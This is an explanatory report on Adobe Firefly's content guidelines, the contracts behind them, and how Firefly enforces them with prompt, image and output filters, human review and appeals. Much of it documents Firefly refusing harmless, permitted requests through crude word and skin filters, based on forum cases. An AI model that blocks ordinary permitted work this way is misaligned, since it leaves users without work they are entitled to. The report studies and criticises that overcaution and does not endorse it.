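# Adobe Firefly's generative AI user guidelines and content moderation

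## What do Adobe's rules forbid?

Adobe Firefly is Adobe's family of generative AI models. The models make images, video and audio from a prompt, a user's written description of the desired result. Adobe released Firefly as a beta in March 2023 and has since built it into Photoshop, Premiere Pro, InDesign and Adobe Express. In Photoshop, it powers Generative Fill, which fills a selected area of a picture with new content. Firefly is also the name of a web app, where customers can choose partner models from companies such as Google and OpenAI instead of Adobe's own. Most of the training images came from Adobe Stock, the company's library of licensed pictures. Adobe describes Firefly as "designed to be commercially safe" and says it trains the models only on content it has permission or rights to use. However, Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that the training set also included images from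 Midjourney, a rival generator.

That promise concerns copyright and other intellectual property. The limits on what customers may make are in a separate document, the Generative AI User Guidelines (the Guidelines), which Adobe (2026) last updated on 15 May 2026.

### The Guidelines, clause by clause

The Guidelines have six short numbered sections, and the first contains most of the restrictions. It opens with a general duty not to break the law or harm others, then lists nine prohibitions. Adobe introduces the list with "for example", so a request can break the rules without matching any item. The items begin with different verbs (create, glorify, promote, depict, disseminate), so what a user may not do differs from subject to subject.

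Users must not create "pornographic material or explicit nudity", whatever they intend to do with it. The Guidelines make no exception for art, medicine or education. Adobe does not define "explicit", but it comes closest in its general policy on adult content, which covers what people post on its services. There Adobe counts any exposed genitals, anus or female nipple as nudity, and lists exceptions for fine art, documentary, educational and newsworthy material. Adobe writes that its general policies "also inform" the rules for Firefly, which is weaker than making them part of those rules, and none of the exceptions appears in the Guidelines. The general policy is also more permissive. It allows nudity behind a "Mature Content Wall" and explicit sexual content in private storage, so customers may store images on Adobe's servers that they may not generate with its tools.

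The violence clause forbids users to "glorify graphic violence or gore" but leaves them free to depict it. In its general policy on violence, Adobe defines glorification as representing something as admirable, "especially unjustifiably", and graphic violence as staged or fictitious media that show death or serious injury in graphic detail. The general policy is stricter than the clause because Adobe lists graphic violence itself among the things it never permits on its services, though it may make exceptions for documentary or educational content.

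The clauses on self-harm and on terrorism or violent extremism likewise forbid promoting these things but not depicting them. The hate clause covers "hateful or highly offensive content" that attacks or dehumanises a group. Its protected characteristics are race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, serious disease or disability, gender, age and sexual orientation, but not political allegiance. The rule on minors is the strictest. It forbids any sexual depiction of a minor and any depiction of a nude minor, without the qualifier "explicit". Adobe says it may report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these cases.

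No clause mentions public figures, elections or politics, but a picture of a politician can still break several of the general rules. One forbids users to "disseminate misleading, fraudulent, or deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm". Read literally, this covers only deceptive content that is spread and could lead to harm, so a fake that its maker never shares falls outside it. Another rule forbids "impersonating other people or entities". It appears in a second list, with false profile information, bulk uploading by script and schemes to inflate view counts, which suggests that Adobe was thinking more about how people use their accounts than about what their pictures show. In older guidelines for Experience Cloud, its marketing software for businesses, Adobe (2024) gave the same four items as grounds for disabling an account, under the heading "Be Authentic", which supports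 this reading. The remaining limits come from outside law. Users must respect other people's privacy and their rights of publicity, meaning a person's control over the commercial use of their name and likeness.

The second section of the Guidelines, on the rights of third parties, covers copyright, trademarks and publicity rights. A user can violate it just by typing a prompt designed to produce a protected character or logo. Uploading a reference image, which is a picture for the model to edit or imitate, can also be a violation if it contains someone else's copyrighted work.

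The third section covers AI assistants and other features that users customise and share. Users must not set these up to simulate a human-like emotional relationship, to cause or worsen a physical or psychological condition, or to make decisions about employment, education, essential services or justice. Most of the rest advises users to check the output, not to treat it as professional advice, and to keep health records and home addresses out of prompts. The last section also forbids users to "remove, alter, or disable" Content Credentials, the data Adobe attaches to a file to show that AI generated or modified it.

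### Which document binds whom

Individual customers accept three documents at once: the General Terms of Use, which cover all of Adobe's products, a shorter set of Product Specific Terms for generative AI, and the Guidelines. A German version of the specific terms, in force from 17 June 2025, incorporates both those terms and the Guidelines into the General Terms by reference (Adobe, 2025), and a newer version, in force from 23 April 2026, does the same (Adobe, 2026). Breaking the Guidelines is therefore a breach of the contract as a whole, and customers can lose money as well as access. On certain business plans, Adobe defends customers against infringement claims over Firefly output, up to $10,000 per output or claim, but not if the claim arises from a use that violates the terms.

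The April 2026 terms also give Adobe more discretion than the Guidelines do. The company may automatically block a prompt or reference image "in our sole discretion, if we believe" that it breaks the law, the terms or someone's rights. Adobe can therefore refuse a harmless request by mistake without breaching the contract. The same terms require users of partner models to be at least 18. The Guidelines' content rules appear to apply to partner models too, because the terms treat a partner model as one component of an Adobe generative AI feature and the Guidelines govern all such features.

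Different terms may apply to business customers. Adobe's licensing terms for its generative AI features, which took effect on 31 July, have a shorter list of prohibited content. They forbid content that is "illegal, false, misleading, obscene", or that violates the rights of others (Adobe, 2026). The list doesn't name nudity or violence. Its ban on deceptive content is broader than the consumer one because it has no threshold of real-world harm.

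The Experience Cloud guidelines of 23 August 2024 are a third variant, and they apply in addition to any terms the user has already accepted. They ban "graphic violence or gore" outright, along with threats of violence and "illegal activities or goods". A marketing team could therefore break a rule by making a bloody image in Experience Cloud that a Photoshop user is allowed to make.

### Earlier versions

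No complete copy of the Guidelines from before May 2026 has turned up. Forum posts and news reports quote parts of the older wording, and Adobe's related terms cover some of what is missing.

Adobe has had its rule on nudity since it first released the tools to the public. In May 2023, when Generative Fill was new, Harrison Dupré (2023) reported in *Adobe Forbids Using Photoshop’s New AI Features for Nudity* that "pornographic material or explicit nudity" was first on the list of banned content, in the same words as today. In beta terms dated 8 May 2023, Adobe (2023) also forbade any commercial use of the output, a restriction it has since dropped. A forum user, António, quoted a matching clause from the beta Guidelines that restricted results to "personal use only".

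Under terms effective 8 September 2023, the ban on commercial use applied only to features still in beta (Adobe, 2023). Unlike the May version, those terms also barred customers from using Firefly's output to train other AI systems or allowing third parties to do so. The Guidelines had a similar clause by 14 September, when Encartauk (2023) quoted it in *Adobe Generative AI User Guidelines rule* and asked how anyone who sells a picture could stop the buyer from training a model on it. The only reply came from a forum volunteer, who thought the clause was aimed at people copying Adobe's technology but stressed that this was a personal interpretation.

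A document that circulated in April 2024 was most likely the version of Adobe's Additional Terms, the forerunner of the Product Specific Terms, that took effect on 28 November 2023 (Adobe, 2023). Innovation Leader's *Adobe’s End User GenAI Guidelines* (2024) described it as a new list of guidelines with sections on "Input" and "Output". Those sections appeared in the Additional Terms but are not in the Guidelines. A few weeks later, a user tried to copy the actual Guidelines into a public forum post, and reported in the thread *More specific feedback needed when generative AI prompts violate User Guidelines* (2024) that Adobe's site would not accept the text because of the "offensive" words in it.

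The permission for commercial use confused users for years. SuperClara (2024), in *Navigating Adobe's Terms for Commercial Use of AI-Generated Images*, believed that Adobe had recently tightened the wording for beta features, but a volunteer doubted it and thought the clarification dated from the year before. The clause was still in the Guidelines in July 2025, when another volunteer cited section 8 in reply to a question from G26366916e0p4 (2025) about a shop flyer.

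It disappeared in the May 2026 revision. The fullest comparison of the two versions is *Adobe Content Credentials Get Some Teeth* (2026), from The Ledger, a newsletter that tracks changes in companies' terms. Its comparisons call for some caution because language models make them and a non-lawyer edits the results. According to The Ledger, Adobe removed the ban on AI training and the sentence allowing commercial use, and added the section on customised features and the ban on removing Content Credentials. Adobe doesn't explain these changes in the Guidelines.

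Two of the four changes matter less than they seem to. Customers are still bound by the ban on AI training, which remains in the Product Specific Terms of April 2026. Adobe's terms had forbidden users to remove the Credentials label since the beta terms of May 2023, although The Ledger writes that users had previously been free to do as they liked with it. The loss of the commercial-use sentence does make the rules less clear, though the April terms contain no general ban on commercial use either.

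The date of the violence clause's present wording is unknown. The newsletter lists no change to the clause, so either the word "glorify" was already there before May 2026 or the comparison missed the change. The outright ban in the Experience Cloud guidelines may preserve older wording that the two documents once shared, but no surviving quotation confirms that.

### Three requests

A user who asks for an oil painting of a reclining nude in the manner of Titian cannot rely on artistic intent, because the Guidelines contain no exception for it. The picture is hardly pornographic, so whether it is allowed depends on the meaning of "explicit nudity". Under the body parts listed in Adobe's general policy, the picture counts as nudity if the figure faces the viewer, but not if she lies with her back to the viewer. The cautious reading is that the clause forbids the front view, but "explicit" could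 also mean something more than exposure, such as a sexual emphasis, in which case the painting would be allowed. Adobe has not chosen between these readings in the Guidelines. Even if the general policy's fine-art exception did carry over, it might not cover a newly generated picture, since Adobe's examples are works in museums, textbooks and historical materials.

A battle scene is easier to judge. It breaks the rule only if it is graphic and also glorifies violence. Waterloo with smoke, dead horses and bloodied uniforms is allowed because it doesn't celebrate the violence, and a gleaming cavalry charge with no visible wounds is allowed because it isn't graphic, though it may celebrate war. Adobe decides whether a picture does both, which can be unclear. A picture of a triumphant general surrounded by severed limbs may glorify the general, the victory or the killing, and the Guidelines don't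 explain how to tell which. Firefly may also refuse a picture that the rules allow.

The third request is for a satirical picture of a president. A cartoon of the president as a king on a melting throne doesn't break the Guidelines, because it deceives nobody and attacks no protected group. The written rules also don't forbid naming a politician in a prompt, though Firefly may handle such prompts differently. A photorealistic image of the same president collapsing at a press conference is harder to judge. People who see it reshared may not realize it is a joke, and Adobe does not specify how likely or how serious the "real-world harm" must be. The Guidelines don't explicitly exempt satire. They leave publicity rights to local law, which can treat a picture that illustrates an article differently from one used to sell mugs. For a company under the business terms of July 2026, even the cartoon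 is less clearly allowed, because it shows something that never happened and those terms forbid "false" content whether or not it causes harm.

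## How does Adobe enforce the rules?

To enforce the Guidelines, Firefly automatically refuses individual requests, and Adobe can restrict the account of a user who breaks the rules. A refusal comes with an error message, whose wording suggests that Firefly checks the prompt, any reference image and the finished result separately.

### The path of a request

When the prompt appears to be the problem, Firefly shows the message "Prompt declined" and explains that "One or more words may not meet User Guidelines". GermanInColorado (2026) reports in *Problem with Prompt Declined error for generations* getting this message after asking Firefly to give a photographed mannequin realistic blue eyes. When Firefly rejects an uploaded image, it shows "Your reference image violates Firefly user guidelines and was removed". An inventor complained about this message in Adobe's *Bug Reports* forum after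 uploading a picture of a device for saving bees from drowning. If Firefly removes images after generating them, it shows "One or more images were removed because they violate our User Guidelines", as naturally-hot (2025), who was retouching photos of furniture, reports in *Firefly images "..violate our User Guidelines.." when inpainting furniture*.

The order of these checks (words, upload, results) is an inference from the messages. The closest thing to an official description is a security fact sheet for enterprise customers, where Adobe (2025) traces a request through twelve steps. The browser sends the prompt and any reference image to the Firefly service, which generates the content and returns it. Adobe doesn't mention moderation in any of the steps.

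Other sources do point to checks both before and after generation. In slides for a 2024 talk, *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, Li (2024) wrote that dealing with harm in real time "requires guardrails in pre- & post-processing". Li managed machine-learning engineers who evaluated Firefly. Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president for generative AI, apparently gave a similar account in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *VP of Generative AI at Adobe Alexandru Costin*. According to a machine-made summary by TubeGraph, which may contain errors, Adobe applies word lists and "toxicity detector" models to prompts and runs a filter for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content at the end. Neither source mentions a separate check on reference images. The evidence for that check is the upload message and a March 2026 forum reply, in which Adobe community manager Hajar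 Toutsi told a user that Firefly could not process a reference image "due to nudity".

Adobe has explained the prompt check in more detail only for an early version of Firefly. *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, an undated article by Adobe's design staff, distinguishes denied words from blocked prompts. Firefly removed denied words and drew the rest of the prompt. A request for "Vanna White dancing", which names an American television presenter, became "a woman dancing", and the user saw a notice that Firefly had removed one or more words. When Firefly blocked a prompt, it produced no pictures and showed only the message "We can't process this prompt" and a button labelled "Flag for review". Adobe's staff chose which language to filter partly by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They also warned against long lists of forbidden words, because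 generative models "don't understand nuance".

It is unclear how much of this remains in effect. In April 2026, Adobe's help page still showed the old message for blocked prompts, but forum users were getting "Prompt declined" instead.

The newer message is also unreliable, because users can be told to change their wording when the wording did not cause the refusal. On 24 March 2026 users reported a wave of refusals for prompts that had worked a day earlier. Toutsi replied in GermanInColorado's thread that the error appeared consistently when people used the Firefly Image 5 model with a reference image, and that most of the prompts and images were within the Guidelines. One user had found that a prompt worked until they added the reference image.

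Some refusals also disappear when the user retries the same prompt, according to forum member AlanGilbertson's accepted answer to *keep getting an error telling me the image can't load* (YasmineYsabel, 2026). These refusals probably come from a check on the generated image, which might give a different result each time because the model draws a new picture on each attempt. A fixed list of words would give the same result every time.

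The checks also depend on the model. In *firefly created an image that violates its own user guidelines*, mengelmann (2026) reports that Firefly refused to edit an image it had generated. Toutsi thought nudity was the likely trigger and got the same warning with Firefly Image 5, but OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 accepted the edit. Adobe's product team then explained that Firefly's models and partner models have different moderation rules. Toutsi recommended the partner model as a workaround, although the Guidelines' ban on explicit nudity appears to cover both kinds of model.

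### Human review

Adobe says in the Guidelines that it may review prompts, inputs and results, both automatically and manually, to prevent abuse and filter content. It doesn't say how often manual review happens or what triggers it. Adobe also keeps records of enterprise customers' use that a reviewer could consult. According to the Adobe fact sheet, it logs their generations for 90 days, and with some reference images it stores a thumbnail with the prompt and the user's identity. Adobe doesn't say these logs are for moderation.

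Adobe is more specific about files on its servers, whose moderation it describes in annual reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes online platforms report on their content moderation and offer appeals. In its report for 2024, Adobe (2025) wrote that "in all situations" people reviewed content only after its detection models had flagged it or another user had reported it. In the report for 2025, Adobe (2026) changed this to "in most situations" and added that staff may also look through accounts that they suspect of repeated offences or link to known abuse, based on signals such as earlier penalties or the device used.

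Adobe contradicts itself on whether a person makes every moderation decision. *How to Report (and Appeal)* and the *EU Terrorist Content Regulation Transparency Report* (2026) both say that a moderator reviews all flagged content before Adobe acts on it. But Adobe's DSA report, published on the same day as the terrorism report, describes fully automatic removals. Classifiers, which are programs that score text or images for how likely they are to break a rule, can remove public content based on the score alone. Adobe counted 1,199 automatic removals at the customer account level in 2025, of which 1,188 were for fraud or phishing.

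The two accounts would agree if "flagged" meant "reported by a person". That reading fits the terrorism report, where the sentence follows a description of the button for reporting abuse, but not the appeals page, where Adobe lists automated detection among the ways it finds violations. The DSA report is probably more accurate because it gives figures for automatic removals, though Adobe says in it that it never automatically removes files from private storage.

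### Child sexual abuse material

Adobe's most elaborate checks look for sexual images of children. They cover private cloud storage as well as public posts, but not files that customers keep only on their own computers. The main technique is hash matching. Software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image or video a user uploads and compares it with the hashes of known abuse material. On its child-safety page, Adobe (2025) says it uses Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Google's CSAI Match.

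Adobe's Trust & Safety staff first review every match, then report the confirmed ones to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as American law requires. Adobe sent NCMEC 802 reports in its 2024 fiscal year and says it found 99.9% of the reported material itself. The reports cover all of Adobe's products, and the company does not say how many involved generated images.

Hash matching only finds copies of images already identified as child sexual abuse material, so it is of little use against newly generated ones. To detect new material, Adobe uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. It adds the hashes of the new images it finds to a list that NCMEC manages for the industry. Adobe also blocks prompts that seek such material. According to TubeGraph's summary of the Costin interview, Firefly detects prompts that mention children and either refuses them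 or uses negative prompting, which tells the model what to leave out of the picture, such as tobacco.

### What a refusal costs

Most of Adobe's plans include a monthly allowance of credits, which users spend on generating content. Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* (2026) lists charges of 10 credits for one generation with Firefly Image 5 and 100 credits for each second of Firefly video at the highest resolution. A five-second clip at that resolution would therefore use a quarter of the 2,000 monthly credits in the Firefly Standard plan. Subscribers to that plan and several others have unlimited use of simpler features, such as Generative Fill with Adobe's own models, so a refusal there uses no credits in any case.

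For some time, it was unclear whether refused requests use up credits. In *All the generations failed but credits taken!*, Nasty_Sai1253 (2025) reported in December 2025 losing half their credits on more than five failed attempts, some of which Firefly had refused on policy grounds. The following month, an Adobe community manager told alasdair_2476 (2025), in *Fire fly crashing*, that Adobe refunds credits after technical failures. In *Failed firefly generation*, a volunteer who answered mindcrank1 attributed the automatic refunds to "a recent change".

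Neither of them mentioned refusals, and two later answers conflict. In April 2026, another volunteer said that refunds do not cover "prompt restrictions", in reply to *Credits deducted after Firefly image generation failed with network error* (Kishore27905050am7o, 2026). In May, Toutsi replied to *last two generations didn't go through to creation* (Arron270812047o0l, 2026) that Adobe deducts credits when the user clicks "Generate" and returns them after any error, with "no exceptions". Toutsi's answer is later and comes from Adobe, though the user hadn't asked about a refusal. It also fits Adobe's help page *Unable to generate content or images*, which states that a prompt costs a credit when it results in new outputs. A request that Firefly refuses outright is therefore probably free. If Firefly removes only some of the pictures in a batch, the user may still be charged, because the generation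 finished.

The risk to the account is harder to estimate. On one help page, Adobe reserves the right to disable accounts "for any violation" of the Guidelines and to withdraw access to its generative features at any time and at its sole discretion. In the milder Firefly FAQ of November 2026, Adobe (2026) writes that it "sometimes" restricts accounts that break its rules.

Adobe publishes no scale of penalties for breaking the Guidelines, though it does for copyright complaints. Each valid copyright notice gives the user a strike, and Adobe closes the account after three strikes within a year. Adobe's public rules don't specify whether repeated refusals of a user's Firefly prompts count against them. The penalty for breaking the Guidelines is clear only for sexual content involving minors. Adobe permanently closes, "where possible", the account of anyone it finds to have uploaded or created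 such content.

### The figures for the EU

Adobe's only detailed enforcement figures are in its DSA reports, which cover only the EU. In 2025 Adobe took 1,260 account-level measures over content it considered illegal on child safety grounds. A separate table covers violations of Adobe's own policies. Its account-level entries total 9,400, including 7,675 for fraud and phishing and 251 for child sexualisation or exploitation. None are listed under nudity or violence, though 1,427 fall under "Other". These figures cover all of Adobe's services, so they don't show how many people lost access because of what they did in Firefly, but they suggest that Adobe seldom, if ever, restricted whole accounts in the EU over ordinary nudity.

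The largest number in the report is 925,550 actions for "Nudity and Sexual Content", but all of them were on Adobe Stock, so the figure doesn't measure how much nudity people tried to make with Firefly. Adobe explains in a footnote that Stock removes contributors' pictures under its own submission rules, which do not match the categories in the table, and that some high numbers reflect clean-ups or audits.

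Firefly has no row in the summary of the 2025 report or in the 2024 report, although its public gallery is large enough to matter. Adobe estimated that the gallery had an average of 448,021 monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025 (*Information Pursuant to the Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065)*, 2025) and 700,325 in the second half (2026 edition). Adobe leaves products without data out of the summary tables and refers readers to a spreadsheet for the full list, so the missing row probably means that Adobe recorded no actions under the gallery's name. It may have counted some at account level.

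The report's figures also exclude refused prompts. Adobe counts only actions taken on "content available in the EU", and a refused prompt produces no content.

### Appeals

Users who appeal against account-level decisions often win. Adobe received 328 such appeals in the EU in 2025, reversed 212 decisions and upheld 78, with a median handling time of 22 hours. The reversal rate was 73% among these 290 appeals; the summary doesn't include outcomes for the other 38. This rate is a poor guide to accounts whose owners did not appeal, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. It is also a poor guide to Firefly, because the summary doesn't include the reasons for the appeals. Adobe did give reasons in its 2024 report, where none of the 49 appeals over restrictions across several services concerned nudity. Adobe restored 21 accounts that year.

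Better evidence on nudity comes from Behance, Adobe's site for showing creative work. Users there appealed 513 nudity decisions in 2024, and Adobe restored the content in 428 cases, or 83%. But users contested fewer than 1% of the 55,209 actions Adobe took over nudity on the site that year.

Users who believe Adobe removed or restricted their content or account by mistake can appeal by following the instructions in Adobe's message or filling in a form. Users in the EU may also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but nobody did so in 2024 or 2025.

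A refused prompt doesn't fit that wording, since Adobe has removed nothing and the account still works. A reference image that Firefly "removed" might fit, but Adobe doesn't say whether it accepts such appeals. Adobe's only advice on its help page for prompts that Firefly can't process is to reword the prompt and try again. In a passage about restricted accounts in the Firefly FAQ, Adobe invites people who believe they have followed the rules to contact the company. Users with a refused prompt mostly turn to the forum, where in March 2026 Toutsi was collecting the words that triggered warnings and passing them to the product team.

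## Why does Firefly refuse harmless requests?

On 23 May 2023, a Photoshop user tried to enlarge a picture of a woman in a bunny costume. Generative Fill completed an ear at the top but refused to extend the bottom, which showed only a pair of legs in stockings. The user's post, *Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023), became one of the longest threads of such complaints on Adobe's forum, with 1,389 replies and about 292,000 views by September 2025.

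Adobe soon accepted that some of the refusals were mistakes. In September 2023 a community manager, Caity.psd, warned in the same thread that users might get a "false violation" message and asked them to report it by requesting a review. On 10 November Adobe announced that it had updated the service three days earlier and that users should see fewer errors "on or near skin-tone areas". Pete.Green (2023), in *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)*, wrote on Adobe's behalf that the filters were now "less overly-sensitive" and that the company was still looking for the right balance.

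Complaints about skin continued after the update. Users in the 2023 thread reported refusals for a model in a bikini in February 2025, a clothed professional model in April 2026 and pictures from a swimming pool in May 2026. The update may still have helped, but nobody outside Adobe counted refusals before and after it. It also didn't fix a different kind of mistake. In December 2023, a user who wanted to put a car on a "drag strip" (a racing track) got a violation message for those two words.

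The reports point to three causes: words in the prompt, the content of a picture, and technical faults that Firefly presents as violations.

### Words

Many refusals seem to come from a filter that matches words without regard to their meaning. In May 2023, a user found that Firefly refused "contrail" but accepted "condensation trail", which means the same thing. That July, Firefly refused an illustrator's request for "chicken breast on the grill" for a recipe. In November 2025, *Worst refused prompt ever* (2025) reported a similar problem with "Mary Jane", the name of a type of shoe. Firefly presumably blocked the name because it is also slang for cannabis.

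Firefly may sometimes refuse a prompt because a harmless word contains a forbidden one. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 2024, a user whose prompt for a "lasso" failed suspected that the filter had blocked it for containing "ass".

However, a simple list of banned words cannot explain every refusal. The same user reported in *AI prompt words inappropriately marked as violations* (2024) that Firefly refused "elk antlers with no background" but accepted prompts for deer or moose. A volunteer then generated a picture of an elk with a blue sky and autumn leaves, but a prompt for an elk with a "large rack of antlers" failed. A ban on the word "elk" would have blocked both. By 10 December 2024, both of the volunteer's prompts worked for the original user, and so did "lasso".

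tarat6077285 (2025), in *Adobe Firefly NOT WORKING AT ALL*, had a prompt that was stranger still. It worked when a volunteer deleted either the first sentence or the second, and no single word seemed to be responsible. A classifier that scores the whole prompt, which Adobe reportedly uses alongside its word lists, could behave like this, because removing any part of the text might bring the score below the limit.

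Other refusals may be deliberate. In May 2024, a user making a sign for a video game could not generate an "explosion" or a "triumphal fist", and in January 2025 another could not add a sword to a coat of arms. When the word "pain" blocked a prompt about a police officer, a volunteer replied in *What the heck everything is flagged can't process this promt* that this was not a bug and that Firefly was following the Guidelines. But the Guidelines don't mention pain, explosions or swords. Either Adobe chooses to filter more than it forbids, or its filter is too crude to distinguish a cartoon explosion from a massacre. Users would see the same message in both cases.

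Two refusals from early 2026 suggest that individual words still cause Firefly to reject harmless prompts. In February a user asked for "a sunny day overlooking a desolate alien planet" and traced the refusal to "overlooking". Posting in the thread *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022), the user asked Adobe to tell people which word had caused the refusal. In March stephenw125 wanted a design for the side of a boat to honour service in the US Marines, and reported in GermanInColorado's thread that Firefly refused "US Marine Corps", accepted the prompt without "Corps", and refused it again with "USMC". The similarity of "Corps" to "corpse" might explain the first refusal but not the last. A filter for protected names and emblems could explain both, though it would be odd for such a filter to accept "US Marine". Toutsi replied only that certain words trigger the warning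 in Firefly's own models.

Adobe's forum staff seem to work by trial and error too. Toutsi tested another user's edit and got a refusal every time until Toutsi changed "lessen amount" to "reduce the number", and admitted not knowing why that worked. When a user asked about a prompt for an aerial view of tropical islands, Toutsi blamed the word "sidebars", but the prompt in the thread contains "sandbars" instead.

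### Pictures

Firefly can refuse a request even when the user hasn't typed a prompt, so wording can't explain every refusal. In 2023, the user alberts19067249 left the prompt field empty and tried to use Generative Fill to add the top of a head to a birthday picture of their wife, but the tool refused.

An accidental experiment in *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* (2024) also suggests that the picture being edited can trigger a refusal. Generative Fill would not replace a low-cut shirt in a family photograph with something less revealing, but in a blank document it readily drew a girl in a bikini on a beach.

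Firefly most likely refuses harmless requests because a classifier scores pictures for nudity. Adobe has to choose the score at which Firefly refuses, and a lower threshold catches more nudity but also more swimwear. Users have reported refusals for shirtless men, a man in long swimming shorts and ancient Roman sculptures. One complained that Photoshop mistook the creases in people's backs for cleavage. Hands were a frequent problem in 2023, perhaps because a close-up of a hand is mostly skin. Strictness may also differ between versions of Photoshop. In June 2024, a user reported that Generative Fill worked normally in the standard release but produced violation messages in the beta.

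Skin doesn't account for every case. A user in 2023 couldn't remove a chair, and naturally-hot ran into refusals while retouching furniture.

Some users believe that the filter is stricter with images of women than with images of men. One wrote in December 2023 that it blocked women's bare shoulders but not men's. But other users had trouble with bare-chested men, and one in the thread on Generative Fill could not remove some of a man's chest hair. Nobody on the forum tested matched pictures of men and women, so these posts can't show whether the filter is stricter with women.

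In other cases, a harmless request may produce an unacceptable result. To extend a picture, the model has to invent what lies beyond the frame, and it may draw nudity that nobody asked for. In August 2024, a user who wanted ancient armour on a stone statue got several breastplates with large metal nipples. If Firefly withholds a result like that, the check on the result has worked, but the user sees only a message accusing them of breaking the guidelines.

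The checks can also give conflicting results. In February 2026, T_R_S (2026), in *Firefly generated image gets rejected*, tried to use a picture made with Firefly as a reference image for the next shot. Firefly had allowed the picture when generating it, but now returned a message that it didn't meet the Guidelines. Firefly had also given this reason when mengelmann tried to edit a picture made with it.

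A mistaken refusal may have worse consequences than a lost edit. On 18 September 2024, a Photoshop user reported losing access to Firefly for violating the terms while using Generative Fill, and denied trying to make pornography. A second post that day described the same restriction. No reply from Adobe explains whether refusals had triggered the restrictions.

### The fault of March 2026

Firefly sometimes shows a message about the Guidelines when the problem is technical. In August 2025, Weezypain complained in *Way too strict* that Firefly would not accept a drawing of an astronaut as a reference image. After some tests, the volunteer droopydog500 concluded that the drawing had too little contrast for the image processor and that the message was "misleading".

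The refusals on 24 March 2026 were a much larger failure, and came four days after Toutsi noted a spike in warnings. Mr-McK (2026) reported in *perfectly normal prompt rejected as against user guidelines* that Firefly refused to "mow the grass around the building", draw coloured trails leading to a bar chart, or give a cartoon character a thin black moustache. Toutsi acknowledged that most of these requests were within the Guidelines and that the problem came from using reference images with Firefly Image 5.

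Before Toutsi's explanation had spread, a user in the same thread called peterl82656149 asked Firefly for duckweed on a lake in the style of a children's book. A volunteer advised removing the word "children", reasoning that Firefly never draws anything to do with them. The fault is a better explanation, because the prompt had already worked once without a reference image. Another user had also just generated a child in pyjamas looking at the stars, and had trouble only when trying to edit the picture. Firefly does refuse some pictures of children. In April, Toutsi told a user in RyanCDean's thread *Adobe Firefly is not working under any model* (2026) that a request had failed because the reference images included children.

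Adobe doesn't seem to have announced a fix. On 1 June the pinned reply still contained a promise to "work toward" one. Pingoru's *Adobe Creative Cloud incident* (2026), an outside log of Adobe's status page, lists a minor Firefly incident that began at midnight UTC on 24 March and ended at 20:45. The start roughly fits a user's report that everything had worked until 6 p.m. the previous day, if that user was in North America. But the log gives no cause, and IsDown's *Outage in Firefly* (2026), a similar log, lists that day's incident as lasting only 1.3 hours.

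Better evidence comes from early May, when Toutsi tried to reproduce a failure that jonmaior described in *None of my Firefly generations have worked for perhaps the last week*. Toutsi used jonmaior's model, prompt and reference image, and the request succeeded. The model was apparently Firefly Image 5, so the general fault had probably ended by 5 May. It may have ended on the day it began.

Individual refusals continued after it ended. On 19 April, a user posted a long prompt for a video of a Honda driving through a desert, with no people or landmarks, and asked which words were offensive.

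### How common are mistaken refusals?

The forum posts prove that Firefly makes mistakes, especially where Adobe's staff reproduced or admitted them, but they can't show how often. People post when something goes wrong, and the same person may post many times. The reply counts also include volunteers' advice and arguments about censorship. Above all, Adobe doesn't publish how many requests Firefly handles or refuses, so there is nothing to compare the complaints with.

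Some complaints are about intended refusals or technical errors rather than moderation mistakes. GlennWilliams (2025), in *False flag*, could not animate a card with a logo on it, and a volunteer explained that Firefly doesn't generate content based on trademarks. The user had permission to use the logo, but Firefly had no way to verify that. In *CENSORHIP* (2025), an angry user mistook a technical error for a refusal. A volunteer pointed out that Firefly shows a puppy for errors and a monkey for refusals, and this user had seen the puppy. Other reports are impossible to confirm. In August 2026, a user complained in *Issue with prompting in Firefly* that Firefly rejected even "the bunny jumps", but when droopydog500 tried a prompt from the post in three Firefly models and three partner models, all six produced pictures.

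An independent test would be more useful, but no press test or academic audit that measures Firefly's mistaken refusals has been found. The closest study, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024), compared the written rules of five companies, including Adobe. It then tried 161 prompts on five image generators, but Firefly was not one of them. Three of the five came from Stability AI, and the others were Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

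About 24% of the 805 attempts triggered some form of moderation. That figure doesn't estimate the usual error rate, even for those five models, because Riccio and colleagues chose stigmatized subjects such as illness, sex work and nudity. Their results do show that crude filtering is common in the industry. All five models refused every prompt containing the word "nude", even one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Some of them drew famous nudes when the prompt left the word out, which led the researchers to suspect keyword matching. A swimwear designer made much the same complaint about Google's image model in *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

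### The dispute over nudity

The Guidelines don't forbid swimwear, so a photographer whose swimwear pictures Firefly refuses can cite them. Photographers of nudes will find it harder to argue their case, because they object to the rule itself or to how broadly Adobe applies it.

Steven Williams made that case in a February 2024 letter, *Nudity and other issues which appear to violate Adobe Generative AI Guidelines*. Williams, who photographs classical nudes and has exhibited in museums, mainly wanted help with the backgrounds. He proposed that Adobe verify professional artists and offer them a less restricted version with safeguards against misuse. He also asked for clearer guidelines and an advisory panel of artists and photographers.

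Two other photographers wanted to edit only the background. One wanted to extend the white backdrop behind a pregnant woman whose intimate areas were covered, and the other wanted to remove objects from behind women in lingerie. KissMyKite, who reports shooting for *Vogue* and *Sports Illustrated Swimsuit*, wrote in *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* that shorts and backless dresses were enough to disrupt the work. In the same thread, MatrDatr asked for a message specifying what is unacceptable.

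The request for reasons is the easiest to defend because it requires no change to the rule and would help people with harmless prompts as much as photographers. Exact reasons would also help people who want to get around the filter, but Firefly could withhold the details and still tell users reliably whether the prompt, the picture or a technical fault caused the refusal.

Verified access is more difficult because proof that someone is a professional photographer doesn't prove that the person in the picture agreed to have AI alter it. Adobe Stock already asks contributors for model releases, according to a forum volunteer, so Adobe has some experience with checking consent. Checking consent for every private edit would be slow, and many photographers would dislike it.

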